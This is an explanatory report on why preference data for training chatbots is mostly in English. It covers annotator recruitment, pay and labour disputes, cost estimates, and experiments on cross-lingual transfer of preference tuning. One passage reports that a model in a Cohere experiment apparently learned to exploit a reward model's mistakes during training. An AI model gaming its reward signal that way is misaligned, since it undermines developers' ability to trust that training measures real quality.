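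Participants filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose. Some conversations had to be about something important to them or controversial in their community, culture or country. Up to four models answered the first message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest-rated answer then continued the conversation. The 1,500 participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated 68,371 answers. Researchers can turn these ratings into comparisons by checking which of two answers got the higher score.

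PRISM gave its participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so their ratings reflect personal opinion more directly than the choices of trained annotators do. The dataset links each rating to an anonymized profile with the participant's age, religion, education and countries of birth and residence. Most preference data can't be used to study whether older and younger people prefer different answers, because it doesn't include the raters' ages.

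The number of countries is based on where participants were born, so someone born in Kenya who has lived in London since childhood adds Kenya to the list. Kirk and colleagues aimed for 300 people each from Britain and the United States, to match the makeup of those populations. These two groups make up about 40% of the sample, while the two countries have about 5% of the world's population. Elsewhere, the team ran separate studies in 33 countries and set quotas so that each region had similar numbers of participants. Without the quotas, Europeans and North Americans would have dominated, because most of Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States live in those regions.

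When such a project adds a country, it adds only that country's English speakers. Rowena, the invented annotator from Manila, could have taken part in PRISM, but a neighbour who speaks only Tagalog could not. In countries where people mainly learn English at school, those who speak it well tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. Kirk and colleagues write that their sample skews towards white, Western and educated people.

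Even people who meet the language requirement may answer differently in English than in their first language. A participant from Jakarta who asks about a quarrel with her mother-in-law has to describe it in English, and the models reply with English conventions for giving advice. Her rating shows which English answer she liked best, but not whether she would have liked the same advice in Indonesian, where she might expect a different way of addressing an older relative.

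The same skew appears in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years. The participants generally preferred a version of Meta's Llama tuned on the original PRISM ratings to the ordinary version. This is useful evidence about people like those in PRISM, but it doesn't show whether a Tagalog or Hausa speaker with no English would notice any improvement.

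### Meta's figures for Llama 3

PRISM and HelpSteer3-Preference are public datasets, and the comparisons used to train a commercial model may be quite different. Meta published a rare breakdown of its data for Llama 3, released in 2024. The table compares Meta's preference data with its example answers.

| Category | Share of comparisons | Share of example answers |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
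| Programming | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| **Multilingual** | **5.2%** | **3.0%** |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.1% |
| Long documents | – | 0.1% |

At least 82% of Meta's comparisons were therefore in English. If the programming and reasoning comparisons were in English too, the share was about 95%. Multilingual comparisons make up a larger share of the public dataset HelpSteer3-Preference (19.9%) than of Meta's data (5.2%).

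Meta's table gives a single figure for all languages other than English. The company collected multilingual example answers in German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. If the comparisons covered the same seven languages, each made up 0.7% of the total on average.

A different figure from Llama 3 is easy to misread as a measure of preference data. Human annotators supplied 2.4% of the multilingual example answers. This percentage describes the 3% of example answers that were multilingual, and it says nothing about how many comparisons people made in other languages. The rest of the multilingual examples came from these sources:

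- existing language datasets that Meta adapted (44.2%)
- reasoning problems that Meta translated (34.6%)
- answers that a model wrote and a reward model selected (18.8%)

The last group depends indirectly on human preferences. For each prompt, a version of Llama usually generated 10 to 30 answers, and Meta kept the one its reward model scored highest. Meta had trained the reward model on the comparisons in the table, most of which were in English. English preferences could therefore influence which German or Thai answers Llama learned to imitate, even though no annotator had compared those answers.

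### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford University and other institutions, is the broadest regular check on AI companies' openness. The first edition, in October 2023, scored 10 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the average score was 37. One of the questions, cited as an example in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

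Two years later the average was about the same. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average of 40 out of 100, down significantly from the previous year. This edition covers 13 companies, and *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has a report on each. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. The index team wrote the other six, including those on Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

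A company that lets people download its model isn't necessarily open about how it made the model. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers with downloadable models scored higher overall than the eight without. But three well-known developers in the first group, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half of the index.

These scores are only indirect evidence about annotators. The index covers many subjects, including computing power, user data and environmental impact, so a company with a high score could still disclose little about the people who judge its models' answers. Disclosing wages wouldn't reveal the language of the work either, since a company could publish what it pays annotators in Nairobi without mentioning that they judge only English answers.

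Disclosures about pay can also give a general policy instead of a figure. Wang and colleagues report statements from both of HelpSteer3's vendors, but neither statement includes an hourly rate. Scale AI says it bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and Translated says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. PRISM, an academic project, reports that it paid £9 an hour.

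Companies seldom document languages even for pretraining text, which involves no annotators. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's requirements to 41 language model releases. Only two, including Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, met the requirement to describe the mix of languages in their pretraining text. The audit excludes preference data, so it can't show how often companies report the languages of their comparisons. But counting languages in a few hundred thousand comparisons would be much easier than in trillions of words of web text, so difficulty is a poor reason to omit the figure.

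### What outsiders cannot know

When a company keeps its comparisons private and publishes no figures about them, outsiders can't tell how many are in Hindi or Hausa, or whether any are. They also can't tell how many of the annotators grew up speaking the language they judge, or how many used translation software, as some of InstructGPT's annotators did. Public datasets can't supply this information, because developers choose what to release and may keep their largest or most multilingual collections private.

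Feedback from ordinary users may have made paid annotators less important. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the website sometimes asks them to choose between two answers. González Barman and colleagues write that users in 193 countries could give such feedback by January 2024, which they see as a large improvement in diversity. They add that ChatGPT's users are probably younger and better educated than the general population, and that some kinds of people are more likely to give feedback. Outsiders can't see how many of these judgments concern answers in each language, or how much weight OpenAI gives them in training.

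Testing a finished model doesn't show what preference data it was trained on either. A model that gives tactful answers in Thai may have learned tact from Thai annotators, from English comparisons, or from Thai websites during pretraining. A user couldn't tell which from the answers.

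## Why is so little preference data collected outside English?

Public datasets contain little preference data outside English, although many speakers of other languages would judge answers for much lower pay than an American or a Finn. The most likely reasons are that developers order little of this data and that adding a language takes money and staff time before anyone judges an answer. This is an inference from job adverts, contract sizes and workers' accounts, because developers and vendors seldom explain how they choose languages.

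### From order to payment

A developer who wants preference comparisons in Telugu, a language of southern India with more than 80 million speakers, first needs a vendor. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes a typical contract as worth about $500,000. The work arrives in several batches, and the buyer often throws out much of the early ones while the goals are still changing. Vendors can't serve everyone and favour customers with large budgets and well-known names. A university team that wants a few thousand Telugu comparisons is therefore an unattractive customer, however little the annotators charge.

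A developer and its annotation vendor agree on detailed instructions. In English, the developer's own staff can write the examples, read the first batch and see what annotators misunderstood. OpenAI selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, which would be impossible in Telugu unless some of the researchers could read it.

Next, the vendor recruits. Outlier, Scale AI's platform, advertises by language and country. Its recruitment page for Telugu speakers in India, *Fluent in Telugu?*, is in English, so those who read no English are unlikely to apply. Applicants create an account, verify their identity and phone number, and take a skills test, which someone who knows Telugu well has to write and mark.

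Once annotators start on tasks such as choosing the better of two responses, the developer or the vendor also has to check their work. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a training phase, attention tests and human audits of the explanations that annotators wrote. An auditor who knows no Telugu could catch an annotator who clicks at random, but not one who overlooks bad grammar. Widely spoken languages have many potential auditors, but in a language with few speakers, the few qualified reviewers may also be the best annotators.

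The vendor Outlier pays weekly through ACH (the American bank transfer system) or the payment services PayPal and AirTM, so people who can't open a suitable account can't take the job.

Restrictions by country have also created a black market. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, some owners of American or European accounts hire people elsewhere, usually in poorer countries, to do the work, and split the pay with them. A vendor's records may then show an annotator in Germany when the person judging the answers lives in Kenya.

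Researchers can get around several of these obstacles on a small scale. For *CARE* (2025), a dataset about cultural knowledge, they recruited native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, most of them international college students. They paid everyone $18 an hour and had other native speakers repeat some of the judgments as a check. This works for languages whose speakers often study abroad, though these students' preferences may differ from those of people at home.

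### Advertised pay in six languages

Outlier's top rates vary by a factor of four. The table below uses the Telugu page and five others: *Fluent in Gujarati?*, *Fluent in Malay?*, *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*, *Fluent in Dutch?* and *Fluent in Finnish?*. The pages have no publication dates, but all have a 2026 copyright notice. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Language | Top hourly rate | Where applicants live | Skills sought | Stated size of Outlier's network |
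|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | $7.50 | India | Writing | Over 900,000 |
| Gujarati | $7.50 | India | Writing | Over 900,000 |
| Malay | $11 | Malaysia | Writing | Over 900,000 |
| Mandarin | $20 | United States, Canada, Britain | Writing or translation | Over 700,000 |
| Dutch | $30 | Netherlands | **STEM** | Over 700,000 |
| Finnish | $30 | Finland | **STEM** | Over 700,000 |

These rates are not directly comparable, because Outlier asks for STEM knowledge only in Dutch and Finnish, and people with technical training can usually charge more. But Outlier also welcomes translators and professional writers on its Dutch and Finnish pages, which describe the same tasks as the Telugu page: ranking responses, writing a short story and checking facts. So it is unclear how much of the difference in pay is for technical knowledge.

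Location probably explains more of the difference in pay. Outlier states that its rates depend on where people live, their expertise and the project. The Mandarin job is open to people in three rich English-speaking countries but not in China, so its $20 rate doesn't show what Mandarin judgments would cost there. At least part of the gap between the $7.50 and $30 rates comes from the difference in pay between India and Finland.

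The pages may also come from different months. If Outlier's network has been growing, the three pages with the lowest pay are the newest. In October 2025, Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, an AFP news story, included Malay among Outlier jobs that paid $30 to $50 an hour. The later advert offers at most $11. Outlier may have cut its rates, or AFP may have seen a more specialised job.

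Other projects pay much more. Annotators for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. India was one of the project's five countries, so even the lowest-paid annotators there earned nearly four times Outlier's top rate for Telugu.

Pay also varies widely within English. *The AI Training Rate Card* by AITraining.jobs, which collects vendors' job listings, reports that the median advertised rate for English work in early December 2026 ranged from $12 to $160 an hour across platforms. Among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Pay can therefore differ as much between vendors as it does within Outlier's table.

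### Unpaid time

Annotators often earn less than the advertised rate because some of their time is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. John, in Brighton, had a starting rate of $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which at that rate averages $11.25 an hour.

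Other workers estimated they earned much less once they counted meetings, training and administration: about $4 an hour for one in Portugal, under $5 for one in the United States and $7 for one in Germany. An annotator in India, who compared pairs of answers, said Outlier suspended their account for a policy breach and never paid the $20 to $30 it owed them. These are individual accounts, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Outlier replied to the reporters but did not answer their specific questions.

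*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a larger survey by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that low pay is also common in the United States. The 160 American data workers it covered had a median pay of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% got paid when no tasks were available. Their work included many tasks besides producing preference data.

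Companies pay less for preference data when annotators spend unpaid time on it. Unpaid time is common in English too, so it doesn't explain why so much of the data is in English.

### What 10,000 comparisons would cost

If three annotators judge each of the 10,000 Telugu comparisons and each judgment takes ten minutes, the job takes 5,000 hours. The table shows the total wages at different hourly rates.

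| Hourly rate | Example | Total wages | Wages per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 | Telugu or Gujarati on Outlier | $37,500 | $3.75 |
| $11 | Malay on Outlier | $55,000 | $5.50 |
| $20 | Mandarin on Outlier | $100,000 | $10 |
| $28 | Lowest rate for Community Alignment | $140,000 | $14 |
| $30 | Dutch or Finnish on Outlier | $150,000 | $15 |
| $90 | Highest rate for Community Alignment | $450,000 | $45 |

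The totals leave out the vendor's fee, recruitment and quality checks. Ten minutes may also be too short for a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, whose annotators had to write an explanation for each rating. Doubling the time would double every total but leave the ratios between languages unchanged.

Low wages don't seem to have attracted much preference data collection. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 194 comparisons in Dutch and none in Telugu, Gujarati or Hindi, even though Telugu and Gujarati speakers would be cheaper to hire than Dutch speakers. Finnish is missing too, so the dataset doesn't simply favour languages whose speakers are expensive to hire.

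Developers can find cheap labour without collecting data in other languages. They can hire people in India or Egypt, where many of Nvidia's programming annotators lived, to judge English answers.

For the largest companies, collecting preference data costs little relative to their budgets, whatever the language. In a recruitment company's blog post, *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, Lu (2025) cites *Time* magazine for an estimate that each major AI lab spends about $1 billion a year on data made by people. Collecting 10,000 comparisons in each of 100 languages would cost $15 million in wages at $30 an hour, or 1.5% of one lab's annual spending on such data.

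### Fixed costs and weak demand

Wages grow with the number of comparisons, but a developer pays some costs once for each language. These include translating the instructions, finding reviewers, writing a skills test and discarding a failed first batch. If these costs come to F dollars, annotators earn w dollars an hour and the developer wants n comparisons, the cost per comparison under the assumptions above is:

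F / n + w / 2

Suppose a developer already has an English project whose annotators earn $15 an hour, and that starting one in Telugu would cost $50,000 (an invented figure). Each additional English comparison costs $7.50 in wages, at half an hour per comparison.

| Number of Telugu comparisons | Starting cost for each | Wages for each | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $3.75 | $53.75 |
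| 10,000 | $5 | $3.75 | $8.75 |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $3.75 | $4.25 |

Collecting preference data in Telugu becomes cheaper than in English only above about 13,300 comparisons. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 2,435 comparisons in Chinese, its largest language after English. At that size, starting costs matter far more than wages, so a developer who only wants more comparisons will usually do better by extending an English project.

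Fixed costs could therefore explain why small teams stick to English, but they are a weaker explanation for the largest companies, which could easily afford $50,000 for each language. For them, staff time may be scarcer than money. Lambert writes that companies spend millions on human data and partly waste it, and that few teams have the capacity to use it fully. An engineer who has to check a Telugu batch through an interpreter has less time for English, which more of the company's customers use.

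The remaining explanation is demand: developers may not think more data in these languages is worth the trouble. Community Alignment supports this view, because it shows what happened when a large company did want the data. Its 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. That is about 154,000 comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, or 19 times as many as all the non-English comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. (The figure of about 15,000 participants that Ziems and colleagues give is much higher, perhaps because it includes people who only took part in a separate survey.)

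Annotators' complaints about a lack of work also point to weak demand, but they are poor evidence that demand is weaker in other languages than in English, because many English-speaking annotators wait for tasks too. A language annotator in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier sometimes announced tasks at one in the morning and that they were gone by breakfast. Someone in Indonesia had no project that month. If developers wanted more judgments than annotators could supply, these people should have been busy.

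Some evidence also counts against the demand explanation. Outlier advertises for people to rank answers in Telugu and Gujarati, so at least one customer probably wants those judgments, or the company expects one to. Contracts often restrict what a customer can release, so this data may never become public, and Telugu's share of private data could be higher than public datasets suggest. The AFP story in Dawn also reports that as models improve, developers need people with more specialised knowledge, including of less common languages.

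Lambert's remark that vendors have limited supply could also mean that they can't find enough qualified people. If this were the main problem in Telugu, Outlier would probably have to offer more than $7.50 an hour. A shortage is more plausible for a language with far fewer educated speakers online. Community Alignment doesn't rule this out, since its four non-English languages all have tens of millions of speakers.

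Vendors could largely settle whether weak demand or a shortage of annotators limits collection outside English by publishing how many tasks they receive in each language and how long those tasks wait for an annotator. Few tasks and short waits would indicate weak demand, while many tasks and waits of weeks would indicate a shortage of annotators.

### Prompts from existing users

Developers often take prompts from users' past conversations with a chatbot. These conversations provide questions that people really ask, but they include few prompts in languages that have few chatbot users.

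When a language makes up a small share of conversations, even a large log contains few examples of it. In the sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, one in 600 conversations was in Hindi. At that rate, ShareGPT's 90,000 conversations would contain about 150 in Hindi, and a developer would need six million conversations to find 10,000 in Hindi. Even at five times that rate, the developer would need more than a million.

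The shortage can sustain itself. If a chatbot answers badly in Hindi, Hindi speakers may switch to English or stop using it, and the next conversation log will contain few Hindi prompts. People outside English-speaking countries may appear in the logs only as users of English. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about people who train AI, describes an annotator who rated real conversations for the vendor Mercor. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English.

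A company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't face the same shortage of prompts. Its users might have six million conversations in less than a day, so even a language with a tiny share would supply thousands of prompts. It could also ask its users to compare answers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If a company that large has little Hindi in its preference data, the likelier reason is that it samples prompts in proportion to use or leaves Hindi out.

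Developers can also collect prompts without using logs. For Community Alignment, researchers wrote some of the opening prompts, and annotators wrote the rest, along with every prompt after the first exchange. A Hindi speaker could therefore ask about whatever mattered to her, even if no earlier user had asked about it in Hindi.

### Remotasks leaves Kenya

Vendors decide which countries to recruit in, and they can leave at short notice. Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, emailed users in Kenya that it would end operations there on 8 March 2024, according to Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*. Jon Gold, citing a report by the news site Rest of World, wrote that workers in Nigeria and Pakistan also lost access that month. Speakers of Swahili, Hausa and Urdu in these countries lost one way to find paid data work.

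Some workers also lost money. Mophat Okinyi, writing for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces, describes how people in Kenya suddenly couldn't withdraw their earnings. AirTM told them it was freezing their accounts because of claims that they had improperly obtained funds from Remotasks, and it returned the money to the company.

Scale AI disputes that it left workers unpaid. It told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, had closed accounts because their owners broke its rules, and had paid for all completed tasks. In a slightly narrower statement to CBS News, it promised payment for work "in line with our community guidelines". The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about which work broke the rules.

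Developers had released large English-only preference datasets two years before the Remotasks closure, so the closure can't explain why preference data was already mostly English. Much of Remotasks' work was also unrelated to chatbots, such as labelling sensor data from cars. HelpSteer3-Preference, released a year after the closure, still included annotators in Kenya and Nigeria. Losing one vendor makes it harder to recruit annotators, but annotators can only judge answers in Hausa if a customer orders those judgments.

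Nairobi's data workers also depend heavily on a few foreign customers. More than 1,100 people in the city lost their jobs when Meta ended its contracts with Sama, an outsourcing company, according to *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* by the labour rights group Equidem. Equidem accuses Meta of evading responsibility. Sama said it had tried to persuade its client to preserve the jobs and would help the people affected, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs*.

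### Workers organise

Data workers in Nairobi have formed the Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in October 2025. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, describes a newer initiative, Data Workers United, which aims to connect workers across countries and support them in labour disputes.

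Confidentiality agreements make it harder to find out which languages developers collect preference data in. Outlier's workers sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their tasks, and they see projects only under code names such as Cabbage Patch. If annotators could say which languages they judge, outsiders could learn some of what companies don't disclose.

Workers have also sued Scale AI in the United States. In a December 2024 case, a former contractor said the company had promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. Other plaintiffs allege unpaid overtime and exposure to disturbing material. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases with AFP, but said it makes its pay bands clear, pays at least the local minimum wage, warns workers about sensitive content and lets them stop a task at any time.

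In Europe, the dispute is about surveillance. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about how Outlier monitors workers and checks their identity. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses these practices and workers agree to them. By early November, no regulator had found that the company broke the law. Identity checks do help vendors detect traded accounts.

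Better pay and conditions would make preference data more expensive, but the cost example suggests this wouldn't greatly affect the choice of languages. Raising Telugu pay from $7.50 to $15 would add $37,500 to a job of 10,000 comparisons. More stable work might reduce fixed costs, because a vendor that keeps experienced annotators recruits and trains fewer people.

### More money for experts

AI companies now spend heavily on human judgment other than preference ratings. Chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable, according to 凤凰网. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. Companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in fields without such a check. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals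 to teach models their jobs.

The annotator in the 凤凰网 feature, who goes by Katya, saw an advert offering at least $45 an hour and followed it to Mercor's website, which she found suspicious and closed. She applied a few weeks later, after receiving a message inviting her to. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Mercor reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

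Expert tasks in mathematics and science compete with ordinary comparisons for money and staff. AITraining.jobs reports a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for such work open to US residents. At that rate, $37,500 buys about 417 hours, while the same amount would pay for 5,000 hours of Telugu judgments. Companies that choose the experts apparently think they are worth the higher price, which is further evidence that low wages don't determine what companies collect.

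Automatic checks need no annotator, but some depend on features of English. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean entirely in lower case. A program can check the answers and label the one that obeys as better. The Telugu script has no capital letters, so every answer in it would pass. Arithmetic checks carry over easily to other languages, but they don't show whether the explanation around a sum sounds natural to a Telugu speaker.

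The shift may prolong the skew toward English, since developers now have less reason to start large comparison projects in any new language. It can't have caused the original skew, because English already dominated when ordinary comparisons were the main form of human feedback.

### Expected revenue

Developers may also collect less data in languages whose speakers bring in less money. AI companies rarely publish revenue by language, so the best available test is a rough calculation.

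Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month in Finland and $5 in India, and 10,000 comparisons in either language have the same $50,000 starting cost as before. The other figures come from the cost example, and the calculation ignores the cost of running the model.

| | Finnish | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| Starting cost | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $87,500 |
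| Revenue per subscriber each year | $240 | $60 |
| Extra subscribers needed to recover the cost in a year | 833 | 1,458 |

Without the starting cost, both languages would need 625 extra subscribers. The starting cost makes Telugu less attractive because it doesn't fall with local wages and prices. Still, 1,458 people are fewer than one in 50,000 Telugu speakers. A company could justify the project without expecting much revenue from Telugu speakers, if better preference data attracted even a few customers.

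Developers may doubt that collecting preference data in other languages would improve their models much. Their models already answer in Telugu, for example, after training mostly on English comparisons. If those comparisons also improve the Telugu answers, collecting Telugu comparisons would add little.

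## Does preference training in English carry over to other languages?

Preference training in English usually improves a model's answers in other languages too, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. But in the most direct test so far, replacing most of the English data with data in four other languages more than doubled the average gain. Transfer tends to be weaker in languages the model handles poorly. Most of the evidence comes from translated questions and AI judges, so it shows little about whether speakers of those languages would prefer the new answers.

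### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

A multilingual model uses largely the same parameters for all its languages, so tuning it on English comparisons also changes how it writes Telugu. If the model represents "this answer ignores the question" in a similar way in both languages, training that makes such answers rarer in English should also make them rarer in Telugu.

Some evidence suggests that models share representations of harmful requests across languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The paper attributes safety failures in low-resource languages to how models act rather than how they represent the request, since a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

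Reward models may also transfer because preference tuning depends on the difference between two scores. If a reward model trained in English scores every Danish answer two points too low, a good answer gets 1 instead of 3, and a bad one gets −1 instead of 1. The difference is still 2, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the good answer is still 88%. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, argue that a reward model therefore only has to rank answers consistently within each language. This would help if AI judges score some languages more generously than others, as *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) suggests.

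Preference training in English may carry over poorly to languages the model is weak in. It makes some of the answers a model can already write more likely, so it can't do much for a model that struggles to write a Yoruba sentence. This is less of a problem for the best models than it used to be. On Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, four Claude models score 87.0% to 98.5% of their English results in Yoruba and 96.6% to 99.4% in Hindi. Small models can be much worse. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the aim of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages.

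Speakers of different languages may also disagree about what a good answer is. If English-speaking annotators prefer a tactful answer where Tagalog speakers would prefer a blunt one, training that carries over to Tagalog makes the Tagalog answers worse.

### Training in one, five and 23 languages

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this question at the AI company Cohere, reported in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started with Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which had been trained on example answers in 23 languages but had no preference tuning.

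An earlier attempt, using the Okapi dataset, had gone badly. Dang and colleagues report that Okapi's developers tuned a separate model for each language and had ChatGPT rank the answers after they were machine-translated into English. Multilingual models with no preference tuning later outperformed the Okapi models.

Dang and colleagues also used machine feedback, but relied less on translation. They made their comparisons in three steps:

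1. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and translated them by machine into the other 22 languages.
2. They collected two answers to each prompt. Command R+, a multilingual model, answered in the prompt's language. Command, which mainly knows English, answered in English, and a program translated its answer.
3. A reward model that Cohere has not released chose the better answer.

The reward model rejected the translated answer 91% of the time. The non-English comparisons therefore mostly taught the model to avoid translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text.

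The team tried two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the finished comparisons. In RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote new answers during training and the reward model scored them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model with the original on 200 translated prompts per language. The table shows averages over all 23 languages.

| Training languages | Prompts | Method | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
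|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,000 | DPO | 43.3% | 40.6% | 2.7 |
| Five | 50,000 | DPO | 43.8% | 39.1% | 4.7 |
| 23 | 50,000 | DPO | 47.0% | 37.1% | 9.9 |
| 23 | 230,000 | DPO | 50.2% | 39.0% | 11.2 |
| English | 50,000 | RLOO | 46.4% | 38.9% | 7.5 |
| **Five** | **50,000** | **RLOO** | **54.4%** | **35.8%** | **18.6** |
| 23 | 50,000 | RLOO | 54.0% | 38.0% | 16.0 |
| 23 | 230,000 | RLOO | 53.4% | 37.0% | 16.4 |

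The judge could call a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. Every tuned model won more often than it lost.

The paper's headline result, a 54.4% win rate against Aya 23 8B, comes from training in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. Training in English alone, with the same method and number of prompts, produced a net gain of 7.5 points, 40% of the 18.6 points gained with all five languages. Going from five languages to 23 improved results with DPO but not with RLOO, except on a separate summarization test, where RLOO's win rate rose from 65.1% to 70.7%.

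The clearest evidence of transfer comes from languages absent from the preference training. With RLOO, English-only training produced a net gain of 7.3 points across the other 22 languages, compared with 19.4 points across the remaining 18 when training used five languages. Turkish or Vietnamese prompts therefore seem to help with languages such as Hindi. One possible reason is that a model trained only in English learns some behaviours that work only in English, while training on a mixture of languages favours behaviours that work in all of them.

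The net gain in English also rose, from 9 points to 25, although the five-language run used a fifth as much English data. But with only 200 English prompts, the margin of error on the 9-point gain alone is about 13 points, so part of the difference may be chance.

In the largest RLOO run, the model got worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which may be more common in some languages than in others. If so, adding languages that the reward model scores inaccurately can make the trained model worse.

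The experiment has two important limits. No speaker of any of the languages chose between answers, in training or in the test. And Aya 23 8B had already learned to answer questions in all 23 languages, so the results may not apply to a language in which a model has seen no example answers.

### Stray text in other languages

Fine-tuning on example answers can make English preference training look more transferable than it is. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after alignment, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by preference tuning. The four finished chatbots had about seven billion parameters each and were intended mainly for English. The team tested the models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu, and also looked at English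 dialects and at opinions.

On multiple-choice reading comprehension, alignment improved scores in most of the nine languages and never lowered them significantly. The results were mixed on a harder test, in which the model had to find the answer in a paragraph.

| Model | Example answers | Preference data | Question answering | Change in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 13.1% not in English | UltraFeedback | Better in most languages | −8.2% |
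| Starling | Sources overlap with Tülu's | Nectar | Better in most languages | −0.8% |
| Zephyr | 99.9% English | UltraFeedback | Significantly worse in six of nine | −9.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Not released | Not released | Worse in most languages | −12.7% |

Tülu's developers had meant to train it on English. But when Ryan and colleagues ran language-detection software on the example answers in its training data, they found about 33,000 in Spanish, 23,000 in Korean and thousands more in other languages. Most came from ShareGPT. Only 71 of about 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and Zephyr's examples included none. This probably explains why the improvement did not extend to Bengali.

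Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1% of Tülu's example answers, which are separate from its preference data, were in languages other than English. They suggest that these answers helped Tülu improve in most languages, while Zephyr got worse. The preference data can't explain the difference, because both models used UltraFeedback. The underlying model doesn't explain it either, because Starling and Zephyr both started from Mistral 7B. These comparisons support Ryan and colleagues' explanation, but retraining Tülu without the non-English answers would be a stronger test.

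### How well do reward models judge other languages?

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, and guessing would give 50%. The standard English test is RewardBench, which Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated into 23 languages with Google Translate to make *M-RewardBench*. They checked the translations by hand and removed prompts with several errors or with concepts specific to English, leaving about 2,870 pairs per language.

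Every model tested in a 2024 study was less accurate in the other languages than in English. General language models used as judges lost 3 percentage points on average. Ordinary reward models and models trained with DPO lost more than 8, and the worst lost more than 13. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on simple conversations but only about 2 on reasoning, where the better answer is often objectively correct.

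The gap is now much smaller. Anugraha and colleagues tested newer judges on both benchmarks and on IndoPref, the Indonesian dataset of human choices. The first three judges in the table are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and the last two are Nvidia's.

| Judge | Languages of its training as a judge | English | 23 languages | Gap | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 89.7% | 88.5% | 1.3 | 73.2% |
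| R3 | English | 91.0% | 88.1% | 2.9 | 72.7% |
| mR3 | 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% | 1.6 | **74.1%** |
| Nemotron 49B | English | 88.7% | 88.3% | 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Nemotron 49B Multilingual | Several | 89.6% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 68.4% |

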